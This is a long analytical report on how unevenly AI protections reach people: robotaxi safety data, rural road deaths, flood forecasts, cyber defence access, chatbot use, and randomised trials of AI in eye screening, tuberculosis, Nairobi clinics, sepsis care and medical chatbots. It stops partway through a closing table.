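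Chatbot-style models can recommend different care for patients with the same illness. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each rewritten 31 times to describe a patient from a different social group with the same medical facts. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often suggested basic tests or none for patients with low and middle incomes. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

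Because only the description changed, the experiment is good evidence that the description caused the difference. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, where a doctor would see the recommendation before acting on it. The models tested are also older than those on sale now, which may behave better or worse.

Outside audits cover only a few products at a few sites, so it matters whether hospitals test tools on their own patients. In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI told ONC they had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, up from 63% the year before, and 57% had tested most or all for bias, up from 44%. These figures are self-reported, and the survey doesn't record how thorough the tests were or whether hospitals fixed any problems they found.

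Hospitals were more likely to test their AI if they had high margins, belonged to a system or had built their own models, according to *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, an Association of Health Care Journalists article about a study of 2023 data by Paige Nong and colleagues. A small independent hospital that buys the same software as a large one is therefore less likely to find out when the software gives wrong results for its patients. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did not consistently test or monitor their predictive AI were already using generative AI in 2024.

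## Who is covered by AI outside hospitals: roads, warnings, cyber defence and chatbots

Hospitals choose AI tools for their patients. Outside hospitals, whether someone is protected depends on which streets driverless cars use, which rivers a forecast covers, whose software gets fixed first and who thinks to ask a chatbot. In each of these fields, the protection may not operate where most people come to harm.

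### Driverless taxis and the people around them

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, and 95% fewer in which someone was seriously hurt or killed, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

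| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

The pedestrians in the first row didn't book or pay for a taxi, so their protection is a spillover. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for about a fifth of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided (179 of 841).

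People in other cars also benefit, though less than Waymo's passengers do. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% rarer than for human drivers. Crashes that set off only someone else's airbag, calculated by subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes, were about 55% rarer. A Waymo can avoid hitting other people but has less control over whether they hit it.

These are the company's own figures, although they draw on crash reports that the federal regulator requires and publishes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made a separate comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes involving automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this because robotaxi companies had to report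 even a scrape, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported.

Of the 736 crashes, 22% passed this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. There was no reduction in Austin, where the sample was small.

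The study includes too few crashes to show how well Waymo protects pedestrians. It found one pedestrian crash serious enough to count, which gives a rate 76% below that of human drivers, but the data are consistent with anything from 97% below to 69% above. Waymo's rate for cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, based on only three crashes. The evidence that robotaxis protect pedestrians therefore comes mainly from Waymo's own, longer record.

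The close agreement on injuries (82% and 81%) is reassuring because the two analyses used very different rates for human drivers. Waymo assumes 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues assume 1.49. Waymo's rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.28. Even if Waymo's higher count of its own crashes is compared with the lower human rate, its cars have 55% fewer injury crashes. This is a rough check, since the two analyses cover different years and Waymo's includes Atlanta.

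The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. This explains part of the reduction in injuries, but it doesn't change the risk the cars pose to pedestrians.

Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show whether it prevents deaths. At the 2024 urban average of 1.01 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, so Waymo could have had zero or five by chance. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it would take a billion miles to know.

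### What critics count

Another objection is that the average human driver is too weak a comparison. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported on an analysis by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. The analysis relied on only three Waymo crashes and has since been retracted because of discrepancies in the city's data.

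Teoh and colleagues are still right to question the benchmark, pointing out that human averages include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. If a robotaxi replaces a ride with a sober professional, it probably prevents less harm than Waymo's percentages suggest.

The New Republic also argues that robotaxis haven't meaningfully reduced cities' traffic injury totals. The article gives a 2.6% rise in traffic injuries in San Francisco between 2023 and 2025, but the counts it cites, 2,896 and 2,907, differ by only 0.4%. A flat total doesn't show that robotaxis have no effect, because nobody knows what the total would have been without them.

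The national effect is bound to be tiny for now. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. A pedestrian in a typical American town gets almost no protection from these safer cars, because they don't drive there.

Robotaxis may also add traffic. Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* describes a study of California's first thousand days of commercial service, in which robotaxis ran about 45% of their miles without a passenger. Each mile a passenger travels therefore takes about 1.8 miles of driving. If injury crashes are 82% rarer per mile driven, they are about 67% rarer per passenger mile (1.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.33) than if passengers drove themselves.

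Ordinary taxis run empty about as often as robotaxis, so the full 82% applies to someone who would otherwise have taken a taxi with an average driver. But if the passenger would otherwise have walked, taken the bus or stayed at home, the robotaxi puts an extra car on the road and adds a little risk for everyone near it. Crash counts also leave out some hazards. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* lists robotaxis that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

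### Where people die on the roads

*Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 39,254 US road deaths in 2024. Rural areas had far more than their proportionate share of these deaths.

| | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 21% | 79% |
| Share of miles driven | 31% | 69% |
| Share of road deaths | 41% | 58% |
| Deaths per 100 million miles, 2015 | 1.92 | 0.81 |
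| Deaths per 100 million miles, 2024 | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| Deaths in crashes where a vehicle left its lane or the road | 63% | 36% |

Relative to population, rural areas have about 2.6 times as many road deaths as urban ones. People drive further there, and each mile is more dangerous. (The figures go by where the crash happened, so they include city residents who die on country roads.)

Waymo's record comes from slower roads than those where most fatal rural crashes happen. In NHTSA's figures, 72% of drivers in fatal rural crashes were on roads with a speed limit of at least 55 mph. None of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph, and nearly half were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in those years.

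Driverless cars would plausibly help in the countryside, since Waymo's cars very rarely crash on their own and about 30% of rural road deaths involve a drunk driver. But rural roads can be unlit or snowy, with patchy phone signal, and nobody has logged hundreds of millions of driverless miles in those conditions.

Road deaths are shifting towards cities, which favours Waymo's choice to operate there. Between 2015 and 2024 the urban death rate per mile rose by 25% while the rural rate fell by 19%, and well over half of all road deaths now happen in urban areas. So although rural residents are at greater risk, a robotaxi company that works only in cities could still cover the areas where most deaths happen.

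Cities are also where pedestrians are most at risk. Smart Growth America's *Dangerous by Design* (2026) reports that drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024. American Indian and Alaska Native people die this way at 3.7 times the national rate, and Black people at 1.7 times. People over 65 are 18% of the population but 23% of the pedestrians killed. Death rates are highest in areas with the lowest household incomes. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study* cites an earlier edition, which found that the poorest neighbourhoods had 17% of the population and more than 30% of the deaths.

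Robotaxis mostly operate outside the large metropolitan areas with the most pedestrian deaths per resident. None of the five areas in Waymo's safety record is among the 20 deadliest in Smart Growth America's ranking, where Memphis is first, followed by Albuquerque and Bakersfield. Waymo has since started operating in Miami, which is 17th.

Within a city, a service that covers a wealthy area may also benefit people on low incomes. *Measuring inequities in transportation injuries in a Canadian commuter cohort* looked at Canadian adults who went to hospital after road injuries, and compared each person's income with that of their neighbourhood. People on low incomes had more injuries on foot and in cars wherever they lived. The gap was widest among pedestrians in the richest neighbourhoods, where people on low incomes had more than three times the pedestrian injury rate of other residents.

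A robotaxi that mostly carries well-off riders around a well-off district could therefore still protect some of the most exposed people there. How much it protects them depends on its routes. Waymo's cars largely drive where customers want to go, so the danger to pedestrians doesn't directly affect which streets they use.

### Why rural roads are poor business

Waymo told Motor1 that it has "no plans for rural operation at this time" and is focusing on places that already have demand for ride-hailing, such as big cities (*Waymo Won't Go Where Americans Need It Most. But Why?*).

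Suppose a robotaxi costs $1 a mile to run. If it carries a passenger for 55% of its miles, it must charge an average of $1.82 a mile to break even. If a rural car has to drive so far between customers that it carries someone for only 25% of its miles, it must charge $4. (The $1 and 25% figures are invented.) The rural car would also stand idle for longer, and the cost of preparing a new area would be spread over fewer riders, many of whom have less money than people in cities.

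Existing demand for ride-hailing is a poor measure of need, though. The Motor1 writer, who lives in a rural county on the Michigan-Ohio border, booked an Uber days ahead, but the driver cancelled less than an hour before the pickup. Such services are so unreliable there that few people use them. Older adults who no longer drive make 15% fewer trips to the doctor than those who do, so the harm from having no transport goes beyond crashes.

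Relying on robotaxis has risks, particularly for people without a car. A company with few rivals could charge them more, since they have no other way to travel. It would also have little reason to keep enough spare vehicles for an evacuation, because those vehicles would earn nothing on ordinary days. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

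### Flood and weather warnings

People threatened by a flood need a warning as well as a way out, and AI has made warnings much cheaper to produce. World Bank researchers estimated in 2022 that about 1.8 billion people live where a severe flood could reach them, and that nearly nine in ten of them are in low- and middle-income countries.

Traditional flood forecasting relies on years of flow measurements from river gauges, which most rivers in poorer countries lack. An AI model can learn how rain and terrain lead to floods on rivers with gauges, then forecast floods on rivers without them. In 2024, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that on rivers without gauges, their forecasts up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as a leading public system's same-day forecasts. The model is unusual among AI tools because it helps most where there was least data before.

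Google publishes its flood forecasts free on a website called Flood Hub. By November 2024 the service covered areas in 100 countries where about 700 million people lived. Google pays for the service, which fits the argument that warnings are hard to sell, but coverage depends on the company's willingness to keep funding it. Governments also bear much of the cost, since AI weather models are trained on decades of observations that public weather services collected.

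Those 700 million people live in places with a forecast, but nobody knows how many hear about a flood in time. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to the UN's telecommunications agency, so a website or smartphone app couldn't reach them directly.

Cheaper channels can carry warnings to people without smartphones. Phone masts can broadcast an alert to every suitable phone in range without anyone having to sign up or install anything, and text messages reach even the simplest phones. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. People who share a phone or own none still depend on radio, loudspeakers or a neighbour.

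Someone also has to decide to send the alert, and many governments lack the staff and systems for that. In 2022 the UN set a goal of protecting everyone with early warnings by 2027. By 2024, 108 countries reported having a system that covers several kinds of hazard, but fewer than half of the least developed countries did. The UN also reports that countries with the weakest systems have disaster death rates nearly six times those of countries with the strongest. Poverty and bad housing probably explain a good part of that difference. Forecasting has become the easier part of warning people, and most of the remaining gaps are in public services that a better model can't replace.

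### Cyber defence

An AI model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so some developers choose who may use their strongest models. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI vets security professionals before giving them fuller access.

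These are some of the best-protected organisations in the world, but their products run on nearly everyone's computers. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in rural Oklahoma gets the same fix as a bank, at no charge. Giving the model first to the makers of common software could therefore protect more people than giving it to the clinic, which probably has no one who could use it.

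This spillover doesn't reach software that the chosen companies don't maintain. A water utility may run its pumps with specialised equipment from a small manufacturer, and a hospital may depend on a scanner whose software nobody updates any more. Users also need staff to install the fixes. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected did not meet basic security requirements.

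Staff shortages may matter more than a lack of access to the best models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks that use AI, and judged that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A small hospital with no security team would gain more from someone who keeps its systems up to date than from early access to a powerful model. But early access would become more valuable if attackers began to find new flaws faster than software makers could fix them.

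Some companies subsidise small hospitals directly. In 2024 Microsoft offered independent rural hospitals in the United States discounts of up to 75% on security products, but hospitals still need staff to run them.

Poorer countries have less early access to AI cyber defences. All the partners Anthropic named at the launch were based in the United States. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2025, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major attack on essential services, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. The survey measures confidence, which may differ from actual readiness. People in these countries still benefit from fixes to common software, but they benefit less if they use old or unlicensed copies that no longer receive updates.

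### Chatbots

Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, but people in richer countries still use them more. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. The gap had widened by about a percentage point in six months. However, a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists found that by May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. As with earlier advances, the gap between rich and poor countries may be shrinking in relative terms while growing in absolute terms.

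In the United States, Parikh and colleagues found that 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Daily use was 20% to 21% among college-educated adults and 8% among those without a college education. People in lower-income households and people over 60 were more likely to use AI rarely or never. Parikh and colleagues warn against studying AI's effects with companies' usage logs, because they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product.

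The main chatbots have free versions, but companies charge for longer use and stronger models. ChatGPT's first paid plan cost $20 a month in 2023. Parikh and colleagues suggest that income could affect health partly by determining who gets better tools, and so better information, but they say this hypothesis still needs direct evidence. Companies sometimes give away more than the basic version to win customers. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of one of its cheaper paid plans.

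Chatbots already reach many people in distress, but it is less clear whether they make them safer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week, and few health services speak to so many people at such high risk.

Chatbots may help some of these people at hours when nobody else is available. Parikh and colleagues cite work on chatbots that extend mental health support to people whom other services miss, but also research in which companion chatbots made teenagers emotionally dependent. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied nearly 1,000 adults for four weeks and found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

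The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Parikh and colleagues raise the possibility that moderate use helps and extreme use harms. If so, high use among the people at greatest risk would be a bad sign, and counting distressed heavy users as people reached by a protective tool could mean counting people the tool is harming.

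### When free is not enough

Protection seems to reach furthest when it is free or comes from something someone else bought. Flood forecasts cover people who could never have paid for them, security fixes reach computers whose owners have never heard of the flaw, and careful robotaxis avoid hitting pedestrians who have never ridden in one. Protection spreads least when the service has to cover its own costs in each new place, as with robotaxis in the countryside.

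Chatbots are free and work almost anywhere with an internet connection, yet most Americans without a high school diploma rarely or never use AI. Using a chatbot takes action from the user each time, whereas some security updates install themselves. Price may also matter less than it seems for small water utilities, which can get many security fixes for free but lack the staff to install them.

Grand Rapids, a town of just over 11,000 people in rural Minnesota, has a service called goMARTI, part of a state initiative to test automated vehicles in winter conditions. Its eight automated vehicles cover about 20 square miles with more than 150 stops, and it recently extended its routes to the Leech Lake Band of Ojibwe Reservation. Motor1 reports that goMARTI has completed over 40,000 trips since 2022, with an average wait of 7 to 11 minutes, and that riders use it to get to work, school and medical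 appointments.

Automated vehicles can serve a rural area when running them is a public project. Low ridership may be why a company would stay away, since 40,000 trips over that period is only about 30 a day for the whole fleet. Minnesota law also requires a licensed driver on board, so the town gets a useful bus service but not yet the saving on drivers that might make rural robotaxis affordable.

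## Trials of AI tools among people at high risk

A randomised trial can show whether a tool protects people, which a count of the people it covers doesn't. Researchers assign the tool by lot, so the people with and without it should otherwise be alike. Trials of AI in places with few doctors were rare until recently, and some of the most informative ones reported results in 2026.

Most of these trials use *process* measures, which track steps towards protection, such as whether a patient saw a specialist or a clinician chose the right drug. Fewer measure the *outcome*, meaning the blindness, death or loss that the tool is supposed to prevent. Serious harms tend to be rare or slow to appear, so detecting a change in them takes many more participants or a much longer trial.

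### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Early treatment can often prevent this blindness. AI software can grade a photograph of the eye while the patient is still in the clinic, whereas human grading often takes days or weeks.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested AI eye exams in ACCESS, a US trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, of whom 35% were Black and 47% were on Medicaid. Half had an AI eye exam during a routine diabetes appointment. The others got a scripted talk about why eye exams matter and a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the others.

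The trial's design almost guaranteed a figure of 100%, since the AI group had the exam on the spot. But sparing families a second trip is also the tool's main advantage.

The software flagged 25 of the 81 people in the AI group, and 16 of them (64%) then saw an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the 22% is a share of everyone referred, and those patients had no test result to worry them. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs found that the software had missed no disease but had flagged about a fifth of the healthy patients. These rates imply that about 10 of the 25 had eye disease and the other 15 were false alarms. The trial is good evidence that AI gets more young people examined, but it had too few cases to show whether anyone kept their sight as a result.

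An earlier trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of giving patients their results sooner. In 2021, software from the eye charity Orbis screened 823 patients at four diabetes clinics in and near Kigali and flagged 275 for referral. Researchers told about half of these patients immediately and the rest three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral appointment within 30 days, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Rural patients were more likely to attend than urban ones, and men more likely than women.

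A larger trial in Tanzania has since found a bigger difference. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, it included 2,378 people at eye screening programmes in 24 hospitals. Half got an AI result and face-to-face counselling immediately. The others got a phone call once a health worker had graded their images, typically after two to four weeks, according to the trial's published plan, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Among people who needed to see an eye specialist, 35.9% of the AI group saw one within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the others. Those who went took an average of 11 days in the AI group and 37 days in the other group.

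Nearly two-thirds of the Tanzanian patients in the AI group who needed a specialist still hadn't seen one after eight weeks. The AI group also talked to a health worker in person, so the trial tested the two together. Cheaper kinds of prompt contact can work too. The review *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* describes a trial in rural China in which two automated text reminders, without AI, raised attendance at eye appointments from 14.0% to 42.9%.

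The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that four commercial systems differed meaningfully in accuracy when researchers tried them on the same Tanzanian population, so a good result for one product is weak evidence that another will work well.

### Reading scans with few specialists

AI software can read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which kills mostly in countries with few radiologists. In 2021, Peter MacPherson and colleagues reported a trial of it among 1,462 adults with a cough at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. One group got an HIV test and an X-ray that software read immediately. Patients in this group who needed tuberculosis treatment started it after a median of one day, compared with 11 days under usual care. Fifteen of the group's 497 patients started treatment within eight weeks, compared with five of 473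 under usual care. These numbers are small, and the HIV test may account for some of the difference.

The best-known evidence on AI for pregnancy ultrasound concerns its accuracy. Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues (2024) studied 400 women in Zambia and the United States. People with no ultrasound training swept a cheap probe across each woman's abdomen, and AI estimated how far along the pregnancy was. Its average error was 3.2 days, against 3.0 days for trained sonographers using standard machines. Midwives need this estimate to recognise a premature birth, but the study didn't test whether the AI estimates led to healthier babies.

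The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening was much larger, with more than 100,000 women randomised, though it took place in a rich country. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

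Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, since these are often ones that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI was at least about as safe, though chance could explain the small improvement. The time AI saves radiologists would be worth most in countries with few radiologists, but many of those countries also lack mammography machines and cancer surgeons, which the software doesn't replace.

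### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

In Kenya, patients with a fever or a cough usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs clinics mostly in low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes as they type. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for something worth checking and a red warning for a possible danger. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

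*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, after Penda had randomly given half of its clinical officers access to the tool. Doctors who didn't know which visits had involved AI rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinical officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors were common in both groups. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it.

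The raters judged the officers' notes, and two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Software that prompts fuller notes could improve the ratings without improving the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain that difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

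Officers made little use of the tool until Penda pushed them to. In the first month they left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them, and the 4% fall in treatment errors was not statistically significant. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. By the end, 20% of visits in the AI group finished with an unresolved red warning, compared with 40% in the other group.

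A second trial at Penda measured what happened to patients. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the patient died. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

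On those raw figures, the AI group did slightly worse, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 patients and officers without it saw 24. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit, and it makes a large one unlikely.

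The notes improved again. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the tool did not clearly change whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

This may be partly because officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

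The trial was also too small to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failure. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes a co-author, Bilal Mateen, who estimates that this would take about 139,000 people because treatment failure is so rare. Its rarity also means that Penda's patients are not the group most exposed to this harm, even though many live in poorer neighbourhoods. Only 1.5% were over 55, and the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency care.

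### Better scores and the same number of deaths

A far larger share of sepsis patients die, so a trial could in principle detect a change in deaths sooner. Medicare scores US hospitals on whether they follow a 63-step checklist for treating sepsis, and the score affects their revenue. Doctors usually hear about a missed step three or four months later, and only if the case is in the small sample that the hospital must report.

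Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model to check every sepsis case in two San Diego emergency departments at discharge. The trial randomised 66 doctors. Those in the AI group got an email about how they had done and what to improve, and occasionally a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme. Their care met the full checklist for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% in the control group. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups.

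With 301 patients, the trial could easily have missed a real fall in deaths. But the better checklist results may also have done little for survival. The biggest improvement was in the step that requires a large dose of fluid, which doctors missed for 1.7% of patients in the AI group and 13.2% in the other group. A doctor can also pass this step by writing down a good reason for giving less fluid, so some of the gain may be better paperwork. Boussina and colleagues also cite a review that found no good evidence that meeting the checklist improves survival. When a hospital's payments depend on a score, it could earn more from this tool while its patients do no better.

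A Swiss study's results look more hopeful, but its design is weaker. Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, describe a programme at Lausanne University Hospital that combined a standard treatment pathway with AI. The AI identified sepsis cases after the fact and reported on how well wards had treated them. Among patients with AI-identified sepsis who stayed only in the programme's wards, the share who died in hospital fell from 20.5% to 15.3%, while control wards had no such fall.

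Nobody randomised the wards, and the control wards treated different illnesses, such as cancer and heart disease. The share of patients that the AI identified as having sepsis rose in the programme's wards, from 4.3% to 5.2%. If the extra cases were milder, they would have lowered the death rate even without a change in treatment. The pathway could also explain some of the improvement, since staff could have followed it without AI.

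### When the public asks a chatbot

A chatbot has no clinical officer or nurse between it and the patient, so the outcome depends on their conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where they should go for help. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

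When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care, such as a family doctor or an ambulance, in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

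The transcripts suggest that information got lost in both directions between people and the models. People often left out important symptoms in their first message, much as patients do with doctors. A good doctor would ask about them, but the models often answered without asking. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in similar terms, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

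The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly seven out of ten conversations, but many people then left it out of their final answer. The models usually suggested several possibilities, and users had to work out which one mattered. Developers often test models on medical exams, which avoid these problems because each question already contains the relevant facts.

Doctors using AI can also do worse than the AI does alone. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 US doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups.

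Penda's experience suggests one remedy. In an early version of AI Consult, clinical officers had to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The later version checked every visit automatically and interrupted only when it found something serious. A chatbot could similarly ask about dangerous symptoms before answering. Newer models are considerably more capable than the three in the UK trial and may already do this better, so the size of the gap in 2026 is uncertain.

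The trial also differs from real life in ways that could make chatbots look less or more useful than they are. Participants weren't ill, so they had less reason to be careful than real patients, who also know things about their own bodies that a written description leaves out. But someone who is in pain, frightened or unsure of the language may describe their symptoms worse than a healthy volunteer. If so, the people most exposed to harm would benefit less from a chatbot than the trial's participants did.

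### Forecasts for Indian farmers

A forecast also protects people only if they act on it. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues tested this with farmers in 250 villages in Telangana, India, where farmers who plant before the monsoon properly arrives can lose their crop. They randomly chose which villages got a forecast of the monsoon's arrival several weeks ahead.

Farmers who learned from the forecast that the rains would come later than they expected cut the land they planted by about a fifth. Those who got better news than they expected spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. These changes are stronger evidence than a count of messages sent, because they show that farmers believed the forecast enough to risk money on it.

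The trial's forecast came from a statistical method older than the AI weather models behind the Indian government's text messages to farmers. The trial therefore supports the idea that a good early forecast is useful, but it didn't test those messages. It also focused on people who farm land. Landless labourers are often poorer and could lose work when a forecast persuades farmers to plant less.

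### Are gains larger where care is scarce?

An AI tool has more mistakes to prevent where care is bad. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, found some support for this by combining six studies of AI eye screening, including the ones from Rwanda and the United States described above. Overall, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral appointment when AI was used in their screening, and the gains were largest where attendance had been lowest. Leigh and colleagues rate the evidence as low-certainty, partly because the studies' results varied so much.

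The pattern is weaker than it looks because the two largest gains, of 42 and 37 percentage points, came from ACCESS and another US study, which both compared patients whom AI had flagged with patients whom doctors had referred without any test. The other four studies compared AI with human grading. The Tanzanian trial, which came too late for Leigh and colleagues' search, did the same.

| Setting | Attendance without AI | Attendance with AI | Gain (percentage points) | Share of missed appointments avoided |
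|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (not randomised) | 12.0% | 35.5% | 23.5 | 27% |
| Tanzania (randomised) | 18.2% | 35.9% | 17.7 | 22% |
| Rwanda (randomised) | 39.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 | 20% |
| China (not randomised) | 58.4% | 77.8% | 19.4 | 47% |
| Thailand (not randomised) | 70.9% | 89.1% | 18.2 | 63% |

Across these five places, the gain in percentage points has little to do with the starting level. (Leigh and colleagues also give a higher starting figure for Thailand, 77.3%, which would cut its gain to 11.8 points.) The last column divides the gain by the share of patients who would otherwise have missed their appointment. AI prevented about half or more of the missed appointments in China and Thailand, where most patients already attended, and about a quarter or less in the other three places. This does not fit the idea that AI is more effective where care is worse. Prompt news may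 do more for patients who can easily get to a specialist. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies gave patients anywhere from two weeks to three months to attend.

A tool can prevent more harm in a high-risk place even if it is less effective there, because the starting risk is higher. Applying the second Penda trial's result to another group means converting that group's risk to odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk), multiplying by 0.77 and converting back. A starting risk of 2% gives odds of 0.0204, which become 0.0157 with AI, or a risk of about 1.55%. The second row of the table below applies the same calculation to an imaginary clinic where treatment fails for 10% of patients.

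| Starting risk | Failures per 1,000 without AI | Failures per 1,000 with AI | Prevented per 1,000 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
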